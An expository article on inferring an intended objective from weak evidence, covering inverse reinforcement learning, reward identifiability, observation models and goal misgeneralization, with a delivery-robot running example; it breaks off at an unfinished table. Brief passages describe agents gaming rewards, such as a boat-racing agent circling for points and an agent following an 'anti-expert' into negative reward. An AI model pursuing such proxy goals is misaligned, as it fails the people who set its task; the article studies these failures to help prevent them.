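# Recovering an intended objective from weak and indirect evidence

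## The problem: many objectives fit the same evidence

Recovering an intended objective means working out what a person wants from weak or indirect evidence, such as their actions, their choice between two options, or a hastily written reward function. Work on this problem draws on robotics, statistics and, more recently, research into how neural networks generalize. In all of these areas, several objectives usually fit the evidence equally well, and the differences between them show only when circumstances change.

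Suppose an engineer spends weeks watching a human operator steer a delivery robot through a park, from the gate to the café. The operator always follows the dirt path, even where cutting across the lawn would be a little shorter. The engineer wants to write down the operator's objective so that the robot can drive itself. The operator may want to keep off the grass, in which case the penalty is 2 points for each metre of grass and 1 point for each metre of anything else. Or the operator may want dirt under the wheels because the parcels ride more smoothly there, in which case the penalty is 1 point for each metre of dirt and 2 points for each metre of anything else.

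The park contains only dirt and grass, so the two candidates assign the same cost to every route through it, and another year of watching would not help tell them apart. Then the company sends the robot into a street where it can reach the door over 100 metres of pavement or 150 metres of dirt track. If the aim is to avoid grass, the pavement costs 100 and the track 150. If the aim is to stay on dirt, the pavement costs 200 and the track 150. The robot has to choose a route, and nothing the engineer saw indicates which one it should take.

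*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) describes a very similar case. People demonstrated routes to a ground robot, trying to avoid grass and never crossing mud. A standard fitting method was then used to find the number of points per terrain that best explained the routes. The number for mud came out at zero because the demonstrations contained no evidence to raise or lower it. Grass had a penalty, so the fitted reward implied that the robot should prefer mud to grass, a preference nobody had expressed. Two other models in the same experiment kept a range of possible numbers for each terrain. The range was widest for mud, which seems right given the lack of evidence about it.

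### The basic terms

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot being at the fork by the pond with one parcel aboard. An *action* is something the robot can do there, such as turning left. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, such as "at any fork, take the dirt branch". A *reward function* assigns a number to a state or to a step from one state to the next, such as minus 2 for a metre of grass.

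A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, puts these together into a model of a decision that unfolds over many steps. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as a tuple:

(S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ)

S and A are the sets of states and actions. τ gives the probability of each next state once the current state and action are fixed: the robot turns left and, one time in fifty, a wheel slips. ("Markov" means that the earlier history makes no further difference.) μ₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and R is the reward function. The last item, γ, is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. With γ = 0.9, a delivery worth 10 points that lies five steps ahead counts for 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 points now. The total for a whole run is

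G = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

and an optimal policy is one that makes the expected value of G as large as possible.

Many papers simplify R to a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s). In the robot's case, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ might be 1 on dirt, grass and pavement respectively and 0 elsewhere, leaving only the three weights unknown. The simplification helps only if the features include everything the person cares about.

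In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, somebody supplies R, and an algorithm finds a good policy by trial and error. Here R is unknown. It is a *latent variable*, a quantity that affects the data but that nobody observes directly. The operator's feelings about grass, for example, affect the routes. Any evidence about R, such as one recorded drive to the café, is a *signal*.

The *training distribution* is the mix of situations in which a system learns, and the *deployment distribution* is the mix it encounters in use. For the robot, these are the park and the street. *Fine-tuning* takes a model that has already learned something more general and trains it further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. For example, a company might take a network that can drive on most surfaces and train it a little more on recordings from one park.

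### What each kind of signal leaves out

Demonstrations show what a person did with the options available but not why, and they reflect the person's skill and attention as well as their wishes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person cares how close the cup gets to a laptop, but controlling everything at once is hard. They concentrate on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes the laptop at varying distances. The recordings look just as they would if the person didn't care about the laptop, and a learner that mistakes inconsistency for indifference will later carry coffee too close to it.

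A comparison records which of two options a person thinks is better. If someone picks the dirt route over the lawn, we learn nothing about how they rank pavement, and very little about how much longer the dirt route could get before they would choose the lawn.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that even a reward the designer wrote down is indirect evidence of the intended objective. In their example, an engineer named Alice expects her robot to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that sends it quickly to a target and keeps it off the grass where possible. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward does not penalize. A reward that did penalize lava would have produced the same behaviour everywhere she had thought to test, so her reward is no evidence that lava is acceptable, though it is good evidence about lawns and dirt.

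Labels from a weak supervisor, one less capable than the learner, are flawed in a different way. If a trainee labels photographs of terrain as safe or unsafe, the labels reflect both the terrain and the trainee's mistakes, and a powerful enough learner can reproduce the mistakes along with the correct labels.

Text is the least direct evidence of an intended objective. A customer's complaint about muddy parcels tells us something about which routes the company wants, even though it mentions no route. People also seldom write down what they take for granted.

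Collecting more of the same signal does not necessarily help. Skalse and colleagues point out that no number of demonstrations can separate two reward functions that lead an expert to behave identically, and no number of comparisons can separate two that rank every possible run in the same order. They add that this ambiguity is often harmless. A robot that never leaves the park can use either reward function, because both produce the same behaviour there. The ambiguity matters once the robot reaches a situation in which the remaining candidates call for different behaviour.

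### Inferring a reward, or training directly

There are two routes from signals to a working system, and the ambiguity looks different on each.

On the explicit route, a system infers a reward function from the signals and then plans with it. The main example is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Arora and Doshi (2018), in a survey of the field, define as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, so that nobody has to specify the reward by hand. An engineer can inspect the inferred reward and dispute it. If several rewards fit, the system can keep them all, assign each a probability, and slow down or ask when it reaches a street with pavement.

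On the implicit route, a developer trains the system directly on the signals, and its goal is whatever that training produces. Copying an expert's actions is one example. Lecture notes from Stanford list it as one of two general approaches to imitation, alongside learning the expert's reward. Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward is also implicit, because the reward scores the behaviour during training but the finished network does not necessarily contain a copy of it.

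Several objectives can also fit the data used to train a neural network, though no one lists the candidates. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, which both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one a developer gets depends on the network's inductive biases (the kinds of solution that its design and training method favour) and on chance, including the random numbers from which training starts. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) explicitly compares this problem to one in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers had long known that demonstrations can fail to identify a reward. A similar problem arises when an agent trains on the true reward, if some other feature of the environment predicts that reward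 during training but not afterwards.

Many systems combine the routes. A developer may fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train a network against that model, so the ambiguity arises at both steps.

### A wrong signal, or a wrong lesson from a right one

A system can end up with an unintended objective because of *misspecification*, which means that the objective the developers used in training does not capture what they wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues collect some well-known examples. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food and his family. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust can tip the dust out and collect it again. In a boat-racing game, an agent circled in place picking up points and never won the race.

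The other possibility is that the signal was right and the system learned the wrong goal from it. This is *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco and colleagues define it as a case in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it goes on acting capably while appearing to optimize a different reward; their best-known example is a game-playing agent that runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin it was supposed to fetch. *CoinRun* (2023) gives a compact formal version. Let R be the intended objective, E the training environments and E′ the new ones. The agent has misgeneralized if there is some other reward R′ such that

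- in E, its behaviour maximizes both R and R′;
- in E′, its behaviour maximizes R′ and does not maximize R.

R′ is the correlated goal. In the park, "stay on dirt" is a correlated goal for "keep off the grass".

Shah and colleagues show the effect in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, the agent learned to follow a second player, the expert, that visited the spheres in the correct order. The reward was correct throughout, positive for the right next sphere and negative for a wrong one. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent still navigated the obstacles very well, but it followed the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to the next and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward it had received and could have used it to detect the problem. An agent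 that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

They contrast this with an ordinary breakdown. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was also a failure to generalize, but it was a failure of capability, and it did less damage.

The pattern also occurs without reinforcement learning. The same researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which the model evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns, so all ten fit both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering". When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked what 6 was.

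Shah and colleagues call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal when the system does well at the corresponding task without further tuning. They do not claim that the network represents the goal, let alone desires it. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, so an observer trying to identify what a trained system has learned faces the same ambiguity as a system trying to infer the intended objective from its training.

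The line between misspecification and goal misgeneralization depends on what the written cost implies for places that training never reached. Suppose the operator in the park really did want to keep off the grass, and the robot in the street takes the 150-metre dirt track. If the engineer wrote the stay-on-dirt cost, the failure is misspecification. If the engineer wrote the correct cost but training in the park produced a network that heads for dirt, the failure is goal misgeneralization. An observer in the street cannot tell which failure occurred, because the robot behaves the same way in both cases. The training feedback would not differ either, because the two costs agree on every metre of the park.

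The distinction still matters for the repair. If the cost is correct, the engineer can add some paved streets to the training routes and the feedback will favour the pavement, but if the cost is wrong, training on those streets would reinforce the mistake. A system can also have both faults. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that developers may specify a goal imperfectly, and that even this imperfect goal may then generalize badly.

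Making an agent more competent in general does not solve this problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned model of reward. A better world model makes the agent more competent in unfamiliar situations, but it also makes the agent better at achieving the wrong goal if the reward model is systematically biased.

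### Where the problem came from

Russell (1998) proposed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* reproduces his statement of the problem. The learner must determine the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances. It also has measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, if needed, and a model of the environment, if available.

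Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* supplied the first algorithms in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximizes a given reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes Ng and Russell as flipping the problem and trying to extract the reward from observed behaviour. They had two uses in mind: helping an apprentice system acquire a skill, and finding out which reward a natural system is optimizing. The delivery robot could use a learned penalty per metre of grass to rank routes in a new town, where a list of turns through its old park would be useless.

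"Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" calls this ambiguity degeneracy. It first works out the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy is equally good under it. To choose among the candidates, the paper suggests heuristics that favour a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. The choice then becomes a linear program that can be solved efficiently. This gives a single answer, but no particular reason to think it is what the demonstrator had in mind. In the park example, it would not give a single answer, because the two cost rules give every route the same margin.

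Someone trying to infer an unknown objective from a set of signals therefore does better to postpone choosing one. The first step is to find out what even an unlimited supply of the evidence could settle. The next is to model how people produce the signals, including the case where the signal is a reward function someone wrote. After that, the task is to act sensibly and ask good questions while several objectives still fit the evidence. People who train a system directly need to understand how it comes to learn a goal that only correlates with the intended one before they can design training that teaches the intended goal. The problem is harder when the supervisor is weaker than the learner, and it is different for language models, which learn a good deal that their training text never states. The last step is to check which objective the system learned.

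## Working out what the evidence can settle

A learner can work out how much a kind of evidence can settle before collecting any of it, by imagining an unlimited supply. Chance and small samples would then no longer matter, so any remaining doubt would come from the kind of evidence itself.

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of evidence as a function f that maps a reward function to the data it would eventually produce. If R* is the intended objective, the learner receives f(R*). The *ambiguity set* contains every reward R for which f(R) = f(R*), and the objective is *identifiable* if the set contains only R*. They treat a use of the reward, such as choosing a route, as another function, g. The ambiguity does not affect that use if g(R) = g(R*) for every R in the set.

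The delivery robot's two candidate objectives, "keep off the grass" and "stay on dirt", are in the same ambiguity set. They agree if g is the best route through the park but disagree if it is the best route down the paved street.

### Why a reward of zero fits everything

Ng and Russell described the ambiguity set exactly for one case, in which the reward depends only on the state and the learner knows what an optimal agent does in every state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition. A reward R is consistent with the policy π if and only if, for every action a,

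(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is a list with one number per state. P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and P_π is the same table for the observed policy π. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the *value* of each state, which is the expected discounted reward from there if the agent follows π. Multiplying these values by P_π gives the expected value of the next state if the agent follows π, and multiplying them by P_a gives the expected value if it takes a instead. So the condition holds when the agent could never gain by departing from π for one step and then returning to it.

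Suppose a path forks, with one branch ending on dirt and the other on grass, and the robot stays wherever it ends up. If the operator takes the dirt branch, the condition reduces to R(dirt) ≥ R(grass). Any reward that values dirt at least as much as grass satisfies it, including one that values them equally. The all-zero reward satisfies the condition for every policy and environment, because it reduces the condition to 0 ≥ 0.

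No series of experiments can exclude the explanation that an agent is indifferent, meaning that its reward is constant. Amin and Singh add that an algorithm guaranteed to recognize an indifferent agent would have to misjudge some agents that do care, because an indifferent agent may happen to act exactly like one of them. They therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

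The problem also depends on assuming the agent chooses perfectly. Under Boltzmann rationality, where people choose better options more often but not always, an indifferent operator would take each branch about equally often. A steady preference for dirt then rules out the zero reward.

### Changes to a reward that behaviour can hide

Ruling out zero still leaves a great many candidates. Most of them differ from the intended objective by some combination of three changes.

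*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number:

R′ = cR, with c > 0.

Amin and Singh compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars.

*Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

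Suppose a robot goes from A to B to C, where its task ends. Its reward is 0 for the first step and 1 for the second, and the discount factor is 0.9. If B is given a potential of 2 and A and C are given potentials of 0, the first reward becomes 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 and the second becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1. The return from A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9 under the new one. Someone reading the new reward would think the robot's objective favored reaching B and discouraged going on to C, although the robot behaves the same way under both rewards.

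This works for any potential, because the agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained on entering it. Over a whole run the return changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and that amount is the same whatever the agent chooses to do there. Adding a constant to every reward in a task that never ends is a special case in which every state has the same potential. If the task can end, adding a constant does affect behaviour, since an extra point per step rewards the agent for taking longer.

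*Redistribution over next states* applies when an action has uncertain results. It changes the rewards of the individual results but keeps their average:

Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R′(s, a, s′) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′),

where both sums run over the possible next states s′. Consider a gamble that leads to x or y with equal chance, next to a safe option worth 0.5. If x pays 2 and y pays 0, the gamble averages 1 and is the better choice. If x pays 0 and y pays 2, it still averages 1 and is still the better choice. The agent chooses before it knows the result, so its choices reveal only the average. Redistribution also leaves the reward for impossible transitions completely free.

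Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measure how much freedom is left. They study an agent that values some randomness in its choices, with a weight λ, and they let the reward depend only on the state and action. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. The reward

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

makes the observed policy optimal and makes v the true value of each state. There is one such reward for every v. They also give an argument from counting. With n states and k actions, the reward contains nk unknown numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. A learner who somehow knew the value of each state could calculate the reward, but the policy contains no direct information about those values.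 Liking a place and liking where it leads can produce the same choices.

### What each source leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the objective would go undetected with each of several sources of evidence. They assume one fixed environment, unlimited data and a correct model of the person. In the table below, a *run* starts where the task starts, and a *fragment* is any finite stretch of behaviour, even a single step. An *unreachable* transition is one that no run can include.

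| What the learner observes | What it still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| The expected return of every action in every state | Redistribution |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational person | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The exact return of each run | Shaping with zero potential at the starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
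| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of runs | At least the changes in the row above, and positive scaling |
| Choices between lotteries over runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, positive scaling, and rewards of unreachable transitions |

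Surprisingly, noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones, which give only an order. Under Boltzmann rationality, how often people choose the worse option shows how close the two options are in return. With β = 1, someone who prefers the better of two runs 73% of the time reveals a difference in return of about 1, and someone who prefers it 88% of the time reveals a difference of about 2. This is why the rows for Boltzmann-rational behaviour don't include scaling. But the learner has to know β, because a person with rewards twice as large and half the β would make the same choices. The extra information also depends on people's mistakes following the Boltzmann formula exactly, which few people's will.

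Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the learner uses the reward in the environment where it was learned. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that all rewards consistent with a Boltzmann-rational policy rank every policy in the same order if the environment and discount factor stay the same.

Optimal behaviour is less informative. It determines which actions are best but, except in trivial environments, not how the others rank. If an expert at a three-way fork always takes the dirt path, we don't know whether the lawn or the river comes second. This ranking matters because reinforcement learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy, and a robot that fails to find the dirt path needs an objective that ranks the lawn and the river correctly.

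### Small changes that make the ambiguity matter

Suppose someone rigs the gamble so that it always leads to x. The agent should then take the gamble if x pays 2 and the safe 0.5 if x pays 0. The two rewards explained all of the agent's earlier behavior equally well, but they now imply opposite choices.

A change in the discount factor can have the same effect. Suppose the robot at A can either continue to C or accept 0.7 immediately, which ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing is worth 0.9 under both the original and the shaped reward, so the robot should continue. With a discount factor of 0.5, continuing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under the original reward, so the robot should take the 0.7, but continuing is worth 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 under the shaped reward, so the robot should continue.

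Skalse and Abate show that such failures are always possible. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. A small distance guarantees that optimizing one reward causes little regret under the other, while a large distance means the regret can be high. For all three standard models of the demonstrator (optimal, Boltzmann-rational, and one that values randomness as Cao and colleagues' agent does), any change in the dynamics, however small, makes every ambiguity set span the full distance of 1, even if the change affects only one action in one state. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next.

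A tiny change in the odds of the gamble can undo everything. If x pays −549 and y pays 551, the average at 50:50 is 1, so this reward fits the evidence. At 51:49, the average is 0.51 × (−549) + 0.49 × 551 = −10. By making the two payoffs more extreme, we can get any average we like under the new odds.

The example also shows that bounding the rewards limits the damage. If we know that both rewards lie between 0 and 2, the same change in the odds can move the average by at most 0.02. The result therefore shows that demonstrations alone can't rule out failure after a small change, not that a learned reward will usually fail. Any confidence has to come from something else, such as a belief that nobody's reward for x is in the hundreds. Skalse and colleagues add that their version of the theorem relies on letting the reward depend on the next state. If it can't, redistribution is no longer possible,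 though the one free number per state described by Cao and colleagues remains.

### Evidence that narrows the set

If two candidate rewards lead to different choices in a new situation, watching the person in that situation will distinguish them. Someone who keeps taking the gamble once it always leads to x can't have the reward that assigns 0 to x. Similarly, if someone with a discount factor of 0.5 takes the immediate 0.7, we can rule out the shaped reward.

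Amin and Singh turn this idea into a method. They start with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may be worth a little too. Moving the walls distinguishes these possibilities. In one maze, the agent's behaviour shows that y is worth something. In another, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which shows roughly how much y is worth relative to x.

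If the experimenter can arrange any transitions at all, the method has two stages:

- *Find the best and worst states.* The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one or move to the other. Each experiment halves the number of candidates.
- *Measure the rest.* In every other state, the agent chooses between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent has no preference. At that point R(s) = αR_min + (1 − α)R_max.

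The experimenter can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the allowed error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about twenty experiments are enough. The result is exact up to scaling and an added constant, which Amin and Singh regard as mere differences of representation.

Nobody can rearrange the real world that freely, so they also consider an experimenter who can only build walls. In their test, the true reward was 10 on one square of a 10 × 10 grid, 1 on five squares and 0 elsewhere. They tried a standard fitting method on 100 random mazes, one at a time, with ten settings for each. Even the best result was off by more than 5 points on at least one square. This is a small artificial test, but it suggests how poor the evidence from a single environment can be.

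Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough if the learner sees the complete policy in both. Each environment has its own set of changes that leave behaviour as it was. A change remains hidden only if it belongs to both sets, which requires two functions w and w̃ on the states such that, for every state and action,

w(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ τ̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′).

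γ̃ and τ̃ belong to the second environment. If this equation forces w or w̃ to be constant, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. There is one equation for each state-action pair but only two unknowns for each state, so the condition usually holds if different actions have sufficiently different effects. But if the two environments are nearly identical, a small error in estimating the policies causes a large error in the reward.

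*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns the condition into a necessary and sufficient test of a matrix's rank. It also gives conditions under which several experts' behaviour is enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous. The second result may be more useful to an engineer with a particular environment in mind.

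These methods assume that we know how far ahead each expert looks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) drops that assumption. In a toy problem with two experts, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced both experts' behaviour for each pair of discount factors the researchers tried. A reward's uniqueness was therefore no evidence that it was correct, and about 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. In the full set of problems, only the true discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so a learner that assumed the wrong ones would find out.

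Combining different kinds of evidence can also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources rules out something the other leaves open, the combination is less ambiguous than either. In the gamble example, suppose a person ranks x above the safe option and the safe option above y. This ranking is consistent with x paying 2 and y paying 0, in which case the gamble averages 1 and is worth taking. It is also consistent with x paying 0.6 and y paying 0, in which case the gamble averages 0.3 and isn't worth taking. Seeing the person take the gamble rules out the second case. That choice alone would leave open whether y is the better result, but the ranking rules that out.

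Some combinations of sources settle no more than one source alone. In principle, noisy comparisons of runs already settle everything that demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational person could, so adding demonstrations would only save effort. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a single environment, most sources leave much the same ambiguity about the objective, and they consider data from several environments more promising.

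### Other hidden variables

So far the learner has known how the world works and what the person believes about it, but often it knows neither. An operator who avoids the lawn may dislike grass, or may wrongly believe that the lawn is a bog. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a goal and a model of the world, because many pairings of the two lead to the same actions. He describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that an agent's causal model of its environment can be recovered from its choices, provided that the goal is known and the agent adapts well to a wide range of changes. Their method, like Amin and Singh's, looks for the point at which the agent switches from one option to another. We can't interpret the switch without knowing the goal. For example, someone with no preference between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble may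 believe that the gamble gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, or a reward of 2 with probability 1/4.

The limit applies to all kinds of latent variables, including those unrelated to rewards. Researchers on *disentanglement* try to train a network so that each of its internal variables corresponds to one real factor behind the data. In photographs of a path, one variable might track the light and another the wetness of the ground. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer, Lucic and colleagues, 2019) proves that unlabelled data cannot guarantee this without assumptions about the model or the data.

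For example, suppose the variables for light and wetness, z₁ and z₂, are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. Their rotated versions, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, are also independent and standard normal. A model that builds its photographs from the rotated pair can produce the same photographs, equally often, as one that uses the original pair, even though each rotated variable mixes light and wetness. More generally, the theorem shows that any set of two or more independent latent variables with a joint density can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new variable depend on every old one but leave the distribution unchanged.

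The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

Extra information can rule out the mixtures, much as a second maze rules out rewards. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) studies a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses data into a few latent variables and reconstructs the data from them. The learner also observes an auxiliary variable, such as the time of day or a class label. The latent variables must be independent given its value, but their distributions must change with it. Suppose that in the afternoon the variance of z₁ rises from 1 to 4 while that of z₂ stays at 1. The rotated variables now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5,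 so they are no longer independent, and the rotated model fails. With enough different values of the auxiliary variable, and some technical conditions on the network, the data determine the latent variables up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, which need not be linear. Someone still has to find an auxiliary variable that affects the latent variables in the required way.

Another approach is to look for latent variables that any good model would have to share. Levine describes *natural latents*, proposed by Wentworth and Lorell, as a first answer to when the variables of two models that predict equally well must translate into one another. In the simplest version, the parts of the data must be independent of one another once we know the latent variable, and each part alone must be enough to determine that variable. For example, if the parts are two photographs of a path taken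 from opposite ends, whether the path is muddy nearly meets both conditions. Either photograph shows whether there is mud, and once we know that, one photograph gives us little more information about the other.

Suppose two models agree about the photographs, and each has a latent variable that meets both conditions. We can compute the second model's variable from either photograph. Given the first model's variable, the photographs are independent, so the two computed values are also independent. But they always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if they don't vary, so the second model's variable is fixed once the first's is. By the same argument, the second determines the first, so we can translate between them. Wentworth and Lorell show that this result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

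The operator's reason for keeping to the dirt path doesn't meet these conditions. They require that the reason can be inferred from Monday's drives alone and also from Tuesday's alone, but in a park with only dirt and grass, it can't be inferred from either. One model could have a variable for avoiding grass and another a variable for staying on dirt. Both could predict every drive perfectly, and the theorem wouldn't guarantee that their predictions about the pavement match.

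## Choosing a model of how people produce signals

A recording of the operator's drives contains only positions and times. It becomes evidence about an objective once someone assumes how an objective leads to driving. Bayes' rule shows where that assumption enters. If D is the data and R a candidate reward,

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R).

The *prior*, P(R), is the learner's belief in R before it sees any data. The *observation model*, P(D | R), is the probability that a person with reward R would produce D. If the operator drives as well as she can, a drive along the dirt path suggests that she prefers dirt. If she steers at random, the same drive is no evidence of what she prefers, and if she is trying to do badly, it suggests that she prefers grass.

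### The standard models

The simplest model in wide use describes a choice between two options. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

*Boltzmann rationality* extends this to any set of options C and adds the parameter β:

P(c | r, C) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. With β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best option ever more reliably. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one reason to use this formula. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some amount ε on average. Of all the ways of choosing that fit this description, the Boltzmann formula is the most random, so it adds the least to what we know. A larger ε means a lower β.

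In a task with many steps, the modeller also has to decide what goes into the exponent. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* uses Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If the person took action aᵢ in state sᵢ, then

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) Π exp(βQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ exp(βQ*(sᵢ, a)),

where the product runs over the observed steps, the sum runs over the available actions, and Q* is calculated from R. Comparing all possible rewards in this way usually takes too much computation, so algorithms approximate the result or keep only the most likely reward.

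*Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning* scores whole runs instead. With feature totals φ(ξ) for a run ξ and weights w,

P(ξ | w) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(w·φ(ξ′)).

To find the most likely weights, the algorithm compares the average features of the demonstrations with those the model predicts. If the operator crosses 40 metres of grass per drive and the model predicts 60, the algorithm lowers the weight on grass and repeats the comparison.

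When actions have uncertain results, this formula can mistake good luck for a good choice. *Maximum causal entropy* avoids that by describing an agent that maximizes

E[Σₜ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ)))],

where H measures how random the agent's choice is and α is the weight on randomness. This is the agent that Cao and colleagues studied. Skalse and Abate suggest that it captures a kind of caution: a traveller with limited foresight may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections she could miss.

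A learner can infer different preferences from the same behaviour, depending on which model it assumes. Suppose two branches lead to the café with equal reward, but the right-hand one later divides into three equally good paths. A Boltzmann-rational operator takes each branch half the time. With α = 1 and no discounting, a causal-entropy operator values the extra freedom at log 3, or about 1.1, and goes right three times out of four. If an operator goes right that often, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 will infer that she likes something about the right-hand branch, while a learner that assumes causal entropy will infer that she likes both equally.

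### How much the answer depends on β

A person picks A three times and B once. One hypothesis says that A is better by 1, the other that B is better by 1, and the learner starts out thinking them equally likely. Under the first hypothesis, the probability of picking A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−β)). Under the second, it is 1 − p. The odds in favour of A after the four choices are

p³(1 − p) / ((1 − p)³p) = (p/(1 − p))² = e^(2β).

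One pick of A cancels the pick of B, and each of the other two multiplies the odds that A is better by e^β. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.88 if β = 1 and 0.998 if β = 3. If β = −1, meaning the person tends to pick the worse option, the probability is 0.12.

If a person picks A one time and B another, a learner that assumes perfect choice can only conclude that the person is exactly indifferent between them, because each choice implies that the chosen option is at least as good as the other.

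The learner cannot estimate both β and the reward from choices alone. A person would pick A 75% of the time if A is better and β = 1.1, and also if B is better and β = −1.1, so observing more choices cannot distinguish the two cases.

If the model is wrong, more data can also increase confidence in a wrong conclusion. If the person picks A more often only because it appears first on the screen, forty choices in the same proportion still raise the odds that they prefer A from e^(2β) to e^(20β). Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices, but a consistent bias toward one option produces the same pattern of choices as a preference.

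### Reward-rational choice

Demonstrations and comparisons are only two of the ways in which people reveal what they want. They also push a robot aside, switch it off and tell it what to do. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as *reward-rational choices*. The modeller specifies what the person could have done instead, which is the choice set C. A *grounding function* ψ then translates each option into robot behaviour, which the reward can score:

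P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β E[r(ξ)]), with ξ drawn from ψ(c).

| Signal | What the person could have chosen | What each choice means for the robot |
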